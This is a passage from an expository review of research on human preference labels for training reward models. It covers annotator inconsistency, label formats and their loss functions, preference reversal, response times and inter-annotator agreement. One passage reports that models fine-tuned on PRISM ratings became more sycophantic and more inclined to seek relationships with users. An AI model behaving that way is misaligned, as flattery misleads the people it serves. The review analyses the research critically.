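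The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, rated by up to 100 people each. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harmfulness. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other asks the same about teenagers. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator's rating was more than 15 points higher for the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful, and the appendix counts these cases as consistent.

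The three pairs the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence. About 17% of paired ratings on these differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22% for two about finding weaknesses in software and 24% for the reactor prompts. These rates are high enough to concern a developer who collects one rating per prompt. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor pair is debatable. Maximizing power output sounds more like an engineering goal than rapidly increasing reactivity does, and annotators on average rated it 15 points less harmful. That difference in wording can't explain why one annotator went from 100 to 0, but the annotator could have entered a rating by mistake.

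The 15-point threshold guarantees a fair number of inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's scores. If those differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% will exceed the threshold whatever their cause. When the researchers doubled the threshold to two standard deviations, in a wider pool of PluriHarms pairs, 15% still exceeded it. A bell curve would give about 5%, so there are more large gaps than ordinary noise would produce. Some of these gaps will be correct responses to different prompts.

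### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

The paper's most prominent result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts. The measure of inconsistency behind this figure doesn't involve repeated or reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and computed for each annotator and theme

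inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. However, prompts on one theme range from mild to severe, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes between them will also get a high ratio. An annotator who gives 100 to anything that mentions self-harm will get a low ratio on that theme and look very consistent.

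Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the other annotators did, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels toward permissiveness. Another explanation is that strict annotators may vary less because their ratings are close to the top of the scale. Someone whose ratings average 90 out of 100 can have a standard deviation of at most 30, compared with 50 for someone who averages 50.

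Dividing by each annotator's baseline partly corrects for this. If an annotator rates everything between 90 and 100, the variance within themes and the baseline shrink together. But the correction fails when an annotator hits the ceiling only on harmful themes. Suppose a strict annotator rates five fraud prompts 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and a lenient one rates them 40, 60, 70, 85 and 95. Neither rates a milder prompt above a more severe one. If each has a baseline variance of 900, the strict annotator's ratio is 0.02 and the lenient annotator's is 0.41. Ghafouri and colleagues report no check for this, such as repeating the comparison on themes where everyone's ratings stay near the middle. Without such a check, the correlation is weak evidence that unstable annotators are permissive.

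The 18.6% also appears to combine two comparisons. To measure flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11, for a total of 28, or 18.7%. Only the 17 flips, or 11%, come from filtering out inconsistent annotators. Some flips would occur with any half of the annotators, particularly since Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. The researchers give no figure for random halves.

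In the paper's data, inconsistency ratios varied over four times as much between themes as between annotators, and annotators' demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted them. If the problem lies mostly with the theme, as this suggests, a developer would do better to rewrite questions on the least consistent themes than to dismiss annotators. Most annotators also had average ratios below 1, so their ratings had some structure.

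### The objections Ghafouri and colleagues answer

Ghafouri and colleagues rightly argue that a response with no information about values needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that a single noise setting doesn't separate the two. This is their reply to the objection that better statistics, such as a Bradley-Terry model with a separate reliability setting for each annotator, could account for the noise. They also argue that standard noise models handle a bias toward permissiveness poorly, but this depends on the doubtful correlation.

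A large dataset won't average out wording effects if every annotator sees the same wording, because the inconsistency is then systematic. Non-attitudes of the "Hello" kind, where annotators have no real preference, aren't systematic in this way and mainly pull the recorded preference toward 50%.

They take more seriously the simpler explanation that annotators were not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording, and persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear items consistently. But inattention varies with content too. People probably read a greeting less carefully than an answer about slavery, and someone who skims will react to striking words such as "alarms". The three tests don't distinguish very well between a careless annotator and one without an opinion, so inattention remains a plausible explanation.

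On cost, they estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a task with 10,000 annotations would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. This is their most persuasive reply, and it is a good reason to run the check even if you doubt their other numbers. They grant that human feedback may become less important as automatic rewards become more common, but note that it remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across datasets, or whether filtering labels this way improves a reward model.

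### Retests after three days and after two years

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) studied whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, and it included a small but proper retest of their preference labels. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories and compared a response that drew on the chatbot's memories of them with one that didn't. They could rate one response much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Because the questions were their own and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, participants had more basis for a preference than most annotators do.

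Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the other 24 may have changed to "about the same" rather than reversed, since either change counts as a failure. Stronger preferences would plausibly last better, and the researchers used only "much better" judgments to test their reward model. But with so few comparisons, the 15-point difference could easily be chance.

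The formula above gives an agreement rate of 68% if every participant had an 80% chance of choosing one particular response on every pair. The rate would also be 68% if participants had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. A perfect reward model could predict 80% of choices in the first case but only 68% in the second. Telling the two cases apart would take several repeats of each pair.

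OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If people give the same answer when asked again only about 70% of the time on a comparable task, much of the disagreement between annotators may come from each person's inconsistency rather than from differences in values.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. They had fine-tuned one model on everyone's PRISM ratings and another to adapt to each participant's own ratings. In blind conversations, participants preferred both models to the original. Ratings that were mostly noise could not have produced this result, so the PRISM ratings must contain preferences that lasted.

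However, the preferences that lasted seem to be largely shared. The personalized model did only marginally better than the pooled one, perhaps because participants' individual tastes had changed or because each had given too few ratings for the model to learn them. The fine-tuned models were also wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. A developer may not want to train on a preference for flattery, even if it is stable.

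### Reflection before labeling

If annotators construct their preferences as they answer, a developer could help them do it more carefully. Blair and colleagues built a system that talks people through their views before they label anything. It works in these steps:

1. The user names a value, such as respect, and the system shows a few varied examples of an agent's behavior. The user explains in one to three sentences whether each fits.
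2. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider.
3. The user accepts or rejects these, and can go back and reassess the first examples.
4. The system asks about the example it is least sure how to classify. It can repeat this step until its uncertainty is low, though participants in the experiments did it once.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new behavior as that user would.

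In the first of two experiments, 21 people defined respectful behavior for an agent that picks apples on a small grid divided into four owners' orchards. An earlier version of the study, Blair, Larson and Law's *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), gives an example of the system's suggestions. A user might see a guess that they care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then a question about whether picking up garbage or stealing apples matters too. In the second experiment, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk. The conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average, and participants then labeled 50 scenarios.

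The system predicted labels on respect with 68% balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. A version without the reflective dialogue reached 59%. On the self-driving car dilemmas the accuracies were 65% and 53%, but this result is less certain because only nine people took part. Blair and colleagues conclude that, compared with ordinary training on labels, their approach as a whole is most useful where people disagree and labels are scarce. A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels reached only 59% on respect, but the same kind of network reached 79% on the car dilemmas, well above the reflective system.

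These gains don't show that reflection makes preferences more stable. Participants gave all their test labels after the dialogue, and nobody relabeled the scenarios later. The dialogue may only have given the language model a fuller description of views that participants already held. In support of this explanation, Blair and colleagues find that the system did better even for people whose opinions stayed fixed. Only seven of the 21 participants in the first experiment, and one of the nine in the second, went back to reassess the first examples.

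In interviews, though, several participants said that the dialogue had changed their idea of respect. Many began with simple rules about boundaries, and five revised or reconsidered their definitions after seeing the system's alternatives. Someone who adds garbage collection to their definition may have realized that it had mattered all along, or may have adopted the system's reasonable suggestion, and would probably find it hard to say which.

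An experiment could help to show whether the dialogue reveals annotators' existing preferences or creates new ones. Researchers could have people label scenarios before the dialogue, randomly vary which features the system suggests, and ask for labels again some weeks later. If people who heard different suggestions reached similar definitions and kept them, the dialogue would be revealing something they already valued. If their labels followed the suggestions, the system would be creating preferences, and whoever wrote its prompts would be partly choosing them.

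A preference created during annotation can still be useful. When labels have authority, a considered view arguably deserves more weight than a first reaction, and people accept that jurors change their minds while deliberating. But a developer who wants evidence of how ordinary users react to a chatbot needs the first reaction, because those users won't have spent fifteen minutes discussing it beforehand.

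## How the form of the question changes the answer

If annotators construct some of their preferences while answering, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, the form of the question can affect those preferences. An annotator might choose the direct response when comparing the two about the cannonball and the pumpkin, but give both a 5 out of 7 when rating them on separate screens. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to favor the direct response, while one trained on such ratings would learn to treat the two as equal.

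### Eight formats and how a reward model uses them

| Format | What the annotator does | What the developer learns | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two outputs | picks the better one | which is better | forces a pick when there is no real difference, and hides the size of large ones |
| Choice with a tie or "unsure" option | picks one, calls them equal or admits to being unsure | which is better, and which pairs are close | annotators use the extra options to avoid hard judgments |
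| Graded preference | picks one as slightly, clearly or much better | direction and rough strength | people differ in what they mean by "much better" |
| Absolute rating | scores each output alone, say from 1 to 7 | how good each output is | people use the scale differently and give many outputs the same score |
| Ranking | puts several outputs in order | the order of every pair | annotators have a lot to read and may order the middle carelessly |
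| Best-worst choice | picks the best and worst of several | the order of most pairs | the middle outputs stay unordered |
| Ratings per criterion | scores accuracy, tone and so on separately | what makes an output good or bad | a general impression can color every score, and someone has to weigh them |
| Written reasons | explains the judgment | what the annotator noticed, or claims to have noticed | reasons take time to write and are hard to train on |

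A plain choice goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. Ties need special handling, because that formula allows only two outcomes. A developer can drop tied pairs, count a tie as half a win for each response, or use Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives ties a probability of their own. For responses with scores a and b:

P(tie) = ν e^((a+b)/2) / (e^a + e^b + ν e^((a+b)/2))

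Here ν sets how common ties are overall. Ties are most likely when the scores are equal, so each recorded tie pulls the scores together. An "unsure" answer isn't evidence that the scores are close, so the developer should leave it out. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes an early interface that separated the two answers. Annotators comparing clips of an AI agent's behavior pressed the up key for a tie and the down key for "can't tell".

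Graded preferences can enter the loss in two ways. Let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let the gap be the winner's score minus the loser's:

margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(gap)

Suppose an annotator marks a response as much better than another, and it already scores 1 point higher. An ordinary choice would push each score by 0.27, the margin loss by 0.88, and the scaled loss by 0.81. If the lead is already 4, the scaled push is only 0.05, but the margin loss still pushes by 0.27 because it counts only the part of the lead above 3. The scaled loss is simpler because it treats one "much better" label as three ordinary ones.

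When annotators give ratings, the reward model learns to predict the rating directly, and the loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the annotator's rating. When they rate several criteria, the model predicts a rating for each.

InstructGPT's developers split rankings into pairs. The Plackett-Luce model instead treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses and then the best of those remaining:

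P(A, then B, then C) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) × e^b / (e^b + e^c)

In best-worst choice, annotators pick only the best and worst responses. With four responses, these two picks settle five of the six pairs, which the developer can use in the Bradley-Terry loss. Shi also describes an interface in which annotators compare whole groups of similar behaviors, so that one judgment yields many pairs. However, an unusual member of a group may get a label that doesn't fit it.

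A reward model can learn from an annotator's written reasons by training to generate the explanation and verdict word by word, as a language model does with any other text.

### Choosing one option and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that the same person can give opposite answers to two sensible questions about the same options, which is known as preference reversal. They used pairs of gambles with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, people could choose a 99% chance of winning $4 or a 33% chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. People often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the riskier gamble higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

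A common explanation is that people give more weight to information that resembles the answer they have to give. Naming a price in dollars draws attention to the $16, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Similarly, an annotator rating one chatbot response alone may check it against the user's instructions, but a side-by-side comparison may draw attention to whatever differs between the responses, such as length or tone.

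Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked whether rating responses and comparing them gave conflicting results on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others chose between the two responses or called them equal. They combined three people's answers in each format and found that the formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs.

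| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favored the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats had the responses equal | 13.3% |
| One format had them equal and the other had a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favored opposite responses | 14.2% |

Most of the conflict therefore consists of ties in one format. The rating scale probably produced many of these ties, because about 80% of responses scored above 4, which left only the top of the scale to distinguish them.

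Different people answered in each format, so the study can't show that anyone reversed their own preference. Ordinary disagreement between people might explain most of the result. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the combined choices of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and the choices agree 63.1% of the time, which is about as often as people using a single format agreed with each other. But combined answers from three people should be steadier than one person's, so format may still have some effect.

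The reasons for the conflicts are also unclear. According to the paper's abstract, raters favored denser responses, while people choosing between responses favored accuracy. In an example the paper discusses, however, the people choosing preferred the denser response, and the raters marked it down.

The evaluation format affected which model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on choices and another on ratings, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with those of a reference system, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively, too small a difference to favor either model.

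A better test is to have the same people both rate and compare items. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 experts on Chinese painting in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared 612 pairs of them on each quality. The experts' rankings agreed more when they were built from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons also better separated paintings that the experts had sorted into high, medium and low quality after discussion, with 92% success against 86% for ratings.

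The comparisons took far more work than the ratings (45,900 judgments against 3,750), but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal. The advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. That is mildly encouraging for value judgments, although experts on painting share training that people judging moral questions lack.

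In one study, ratings supplied a common scale, which comparisons cannot. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 gave results that differed by an average of 0.28 points without ratings to anchor them, and 0.16 points with ratings.

### Ratings, choices, strengths and reasons on matched data

In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected several kinds of label on the same responses to find out which format trains the best reward model. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. They rated both on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then picked the better one, graded the strength of their preference and wrote down why. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

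Here graded preferences mostly agreed with helpfulness ratings. The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in ratings, perhaps partly because annotators had just given the ratings and wanted to be consistent. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators leaned toward one of them in 45.5% of cases, a difference too small to show up on the five-point scale.

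The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices without strength | 91.5 |
| Graded preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
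| Graded preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then graded preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Written reasons with verdicts | 88.1 |
| Verdicts only, in the same word-by-word design | 90.0 |

Preference strength helped only with the scaled loss. On a test of this size, differences of half a point could easily be chance, so helpfulness ratings and graded preferences perform about equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Training on both kinds of labels worked best, and further adjusting the combined model's weights raised its score to 94.1.

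These results apply to pairs on which people broadly agreed. The researchers removed the annotations furthest from the others, then dropped the 10% of pairs where the remaining answers were too spread out and the 22% where they averaged to no preference. Agreement rose from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.88, which was inevitable because these steps removed disagreement. The researchers might have dropped a question like the one about the father's care home.

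Written reasons may still be useful despite their low score. The low-scoring model imitated free-form explanations of fewer than 7,000 pairs, whereas NVIDIA's later generative reward models write their own reasoning. Reasons can also help a developer find a systematic error. If InstructGPT's annotators had explained their labels, OpenAI could have checked whether the instruction about humility led them to favor hedged answers.

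### What a majority vote leaves out

Suppose 60 people gain 1 unit each from response A and 40 gain 5 units each from response B. If everyone votes for the response that benefits them, A wins 60 to 40. But A provides 60 units in total and B provides 200. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these votes gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's, although B provides an average of 1.4 more units per person.

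This problem is smaller when voters are inconsistent. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry rule, those with 1 unit at stake pick A only 73% of the time, while those with 5 units at stake almost always pick B. B then gets 56% of the votes, though its lead in score is only about 0.2. If 70 people preferred A and 30 preferred B, A would still win with 51% of the votes, even though B provides more than twice as much in total.

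When people's preferences differ, the average benefit of an option can't be recovered from choices alone, however many votes are collected. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fitted scores instead approach a Borda count, which ranks options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives.

Asking only which response is better can lead to the wrong model even when there is only one person to satisfy. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only these choices can always find the model a developer likes best. For example, two models might differ on two prompts, with the first giving better medical advice on one and the second writing with better style on the other. Two developers could prefer the same response on each prompt but disagree about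 whether medical advice or style matters more. Their labels would be identical, so any method would give them both the same model, and one of them would get the model they like less.

The Bradley-Terry model is supposed to infer the size of an improvement from how often people choose the improved version. But nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice, and a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, so the model would assign similar score gaps to both improvements.

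### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. If w is the amount an annotator would pay to move from A to B, the loss is

loss = (r(x, B) − r(x, A) − w)²

Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgments, with no money changing hands, and reportedly took 6–10% longer than they did for plain choices. One label was 6.34, the value of getting a proper answer about data structures instead of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Another was 0.13, the value of getting a more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family".

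The researchers compared two versions of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on labels without a separate reward model. One version used the amounts and the other used only the choices. In the most direct test, annotators also said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. However, annotators who had put amounts on the three prompts may have decided their overall preference by adding them up, which would give the first method an advantage.

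The researchers then trained a chatbot each way. On held-out pairs, the two versions favored the preferred response about equally often. When the researchers weighted each pair by the amount at stake, the version trained on amounts scored 56.7% and the other scored 52.8%. On pairs that differed only in style, the version trained on amounts scored 55.6% and the other scored 66.7%. Training on amounts had apparently made the chatbot somewhat worse on style but better on more important differences, as the researchers intended.

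When annotators give their preferences as amounts of money, the amounts aren't comparable between people, since $5 means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which gives everyone a similar range. This removes the effect of wealth, but also any real difference in how much people care. An annotator with a great deal at stake on every prompt would count the same as one who is mildly interested in all of them. In their theory, they avoid the problem by treating the developer's preferences as the only ones that matter. That suits labels that extend the designers' judgment, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what would benefit the public most.

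A majority vote doesn't solve the problem of comparing different people's preferences, because it counts a slight preference and a desperate one equally. That can be the right rule if labels have authority, since one vote per person is a familiar and defensible way to settle a dispute and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. But a developer who wants the greatest total benefit needs some way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

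The other objection is that the amounts people name are unreliable. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants named prices that contradicted their choices, and people tend to overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum reply that a model trained on amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less error than a model trained on choices. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only the model trained on amounts had learned to predict numbers on that scale. Their results suggest that amounts carry some useful information about importance, but the results come from only a handful of annotators.

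### Response time as a sign of strength

Developers could easily record how long each choice takes. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. If people in the 60/40 example follow this model and the Bradley-Terry rule, those with 5 units at stake will decide more than twice as fast on average as those with 1, not counting reading time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add the most information when preferences are strong, because choices are then nearly unanimous and carry little information about strength.

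Echenique and colleagues prove that, under the drift-diffusion model, choices and response times together can reveal a group's average preference even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious annotator would look like one with weak preferences. The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, their estimate scored about 0.998 against the participants' average preferences. Choices alone scored more than 0.99, so response times could add little.

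Response times did worse on judgments of chatbot responses. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses, with four judging each pair. The method sorts comparisons by some sign of how strong the preference is, then uses the Plackett-Luce model to train the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in score. For response times, it compares only judgments by the same annotator, because some people are faster than others.

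Response times were not a useful signal. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3 points. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times were misleading because annotators also had to grade their preferences and write justifications while being timed.

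A simpler interface might fix that, but speed also depends on how easy a difference is to see. An annotator can spot a spelling error in a second but may need ten minutes to establish that a dose is dangerous. Ranking preferences by speed would put the spelling error above the dangerous dose. Agreement between annotators has a similar weakness, since people agree about spelling errors too.

### Reading and listening

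Annotators' answers also depend on whether they read or hear the responses. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 exchanges from PRISM and presented two responses to each, either as text or in a synthetic voice. The 94 participants each rated up to 20 pairs on a slider, then chose a response or declared a tie.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than between raters or from chance. For a single rater it was only 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging several raters helps:

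reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one. With about nine raters, reliability reached 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, and the difference between them could be chance. By this formula, text would need about 13 raters to reach 0.80. OpenAI had most of InstructGPT's comparisons labeled once.

Both groups were fairly reliable, but they often preferred different responses. Their average ratings favored the same response on only 53 of 100 prompts, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. Two groups of readers would also disagree on some prompts, because nine people can reliably tell good responses from bad ones in general but can barely separate two decent answers to the same question. Agreement was higher when the responses were further apart. But the effect of the medium varied between prompts by more than chance would explain. The preferred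 response changed on 68% of prompts that made no sense without the previous turn, and on 35% of the others.

Listeners also declared preferences on smaller rating differences, averaging 28 points compared with 42 for readers. If a developer converted ratings to labels using a 30-point cutoff chosen for text, many of the listeners' preferences would become ties. Broukhim and colleagues advise setting the cutoff separately for each medium or keeping the ratings as they are. The responses in their study were written for reading and then converted to speech, so recordings of natural conversation might give different results.

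### Matching the format to the purpose

The evidence best supports graded comparisons for teaching a reward model to rank responses to the same prompt. The painting experts agreed more when comparing than when rating, and grading the strength of preferences raised NVIDIA's score by about a point when used with the right loss function. A tie option makes sense if the developer trains on the ties. Otherwise, asking annotators for slight preferences preserves more information.

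Ratings suit a developer who needs a minimum standard, such as a cutoff for discarding poor training examples. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings gives scores with a fixed meaning, where 4 is perfectly helpful and 0 is not helpful. Scores from NVIDIA's best Bradley-Terry model have no fixed meaning, and ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

Separate criteria are most useful for requirements that the developer doesn't want to trade away. NVIDIA's reward model was no better with ratings on all five criteria than with ratings of helpfulness alone. But in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators score each response separately on factual grounding, safety and format before comparing responses side by side. A developer can use those scores to enforce minimum standards.

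Asking annotators for amounts of money is worth trying when a few serious failures matter more than many small improvements, but there is too little evidence to justify replacing choices with it. Rankings and best-worst choices save effort when responses are short enough to keep in mind together, but none of these experiments tested whether the resulting labels are as good as those from separate comparisons.

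## Why annotators disagree and how their labels are combined

Whatever format a developer chooses, two annotators who read the same pair of responses will often pick different ones. One of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things from a chatbot, and a single disagreement doesn't show which. The developer should let other annotators outvote a mistake, but outvoting an annotator who wants something different discards accurate information about users.

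### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. Annotators who choose at random also agree some of the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, and each picks the left-hand response half the time. If they chose at random, they would both pick left on 25% of pairs and both pick right on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

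Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one label is rare. Two annotators checked materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, and on one question they agreed 97.75% of the time. But they gave nearly every item the same label, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa was −0.01. The annotators may well have been right about almost every item, but the result gives no evidence that they could recognize the exceptions.

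Two variants are common. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so "A is much better" against "B is much better" lowers the score far more than "A is much better" against "A is better". Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even if each labels only part of the data, and uses the same scale as kappa.

### Agreement rates since InstructGPT

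Ouyang and colleagues called agreement among InstructGPT's annotators "quite high". Those who labeled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who labeled none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Agreement rates in later studies of similar judgments are no higher. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, researchers hired 16 of the 50 people they tested on ten easy pairs. Those hired still agreed only 67% of the time on average, with rates from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task. Student annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness judgments and 86% of harmlessness judgments. Rates near 70% may be close to the maximum for such questions, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated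 their own choices only 68% of the time.

Agreement is much higher on concrete questions about a single response. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators judged 720 English responses. They never disagreed about whether the model had refused, but disagreed in 4.4% of cases about whether the response was harmful and in 9.6% about whether it was helpful. Judging another person's state of mind is harder. Raters in *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) judged how distressed the writers of online posts were, and alpha was only about 0.29 to 0.54, even among raters who shared a demographic identity with the community in question.

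Some published agreement rates are high because researchers removed the disagreement first, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2-Preference. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues filtered a later dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons in the same way, keeping the closest three of up to five labels, and reported a weighted kappa of 0.89. They also dropped the most divided comparisons, and one reason they gave was that such tasks were "overly subjective". In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after similar filtering and other quality measures.

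Keeping only the closest three labels can produce agreement even when annotators answer at random. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, at least three will always match, so the three labels kept will agree perfectly. The effect is weaker on a scale with more options, but a kappa computed after such filtering is still a poor measure of how much people agree.

### Mistakes, unclear prompts, definitions, tastes and values

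Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake, such as overlooking a false claim, which a second look should fix. They may also disagree because the prompt is unclear and each has judged correctly under a different reading of it. When a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one annotator may want the chatbot to describe itself in character while another expects it to wait for database commands, and only the user could say which is right.

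Annotators may also interpret the criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean complete, while another takes it to mean quick to use. If they agree once the developer defines the word, they disagreed only about its meaning. If they understand the word the same way and still choose differently, they may have different tastes in style or different values, which a definition won't reconcile. For example, one grieving user might want a chatbot to affirm their faith, while another might want secular comfort.

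In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for these causes in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, using individual labels that the datasets' creators had previously published only in combined form. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Before any filtering, agreement between annotators (kappa) was only 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

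The researchers then sorted samples of divided pairs by cause. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals (four categories) | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

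Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref pair, the two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Disagreements about values appear mainly in the refusals category, for instance over whether a chatbot should describe acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. These disagreements are more common in MultiPref, which includes prompts designed to test harmlessness, so the share of disagreements due to each cause depends heavily on which prompts the developer collects.

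Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than errors, but the table doesn't quite establish this. Two responses may differ in length without that being why annotators disagreed, and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (a kappa of about 0.59). Ordinary inconsistency could also explain many of the disagreements. If every annotator had the same preference but followed it only 90% of the time, the four annotators on a MultiPref pair would still disagree 34% of the time. The better evidence is the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, since undecided annotators are less likely to express strong preferences.

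### How much principles leave to the annotator

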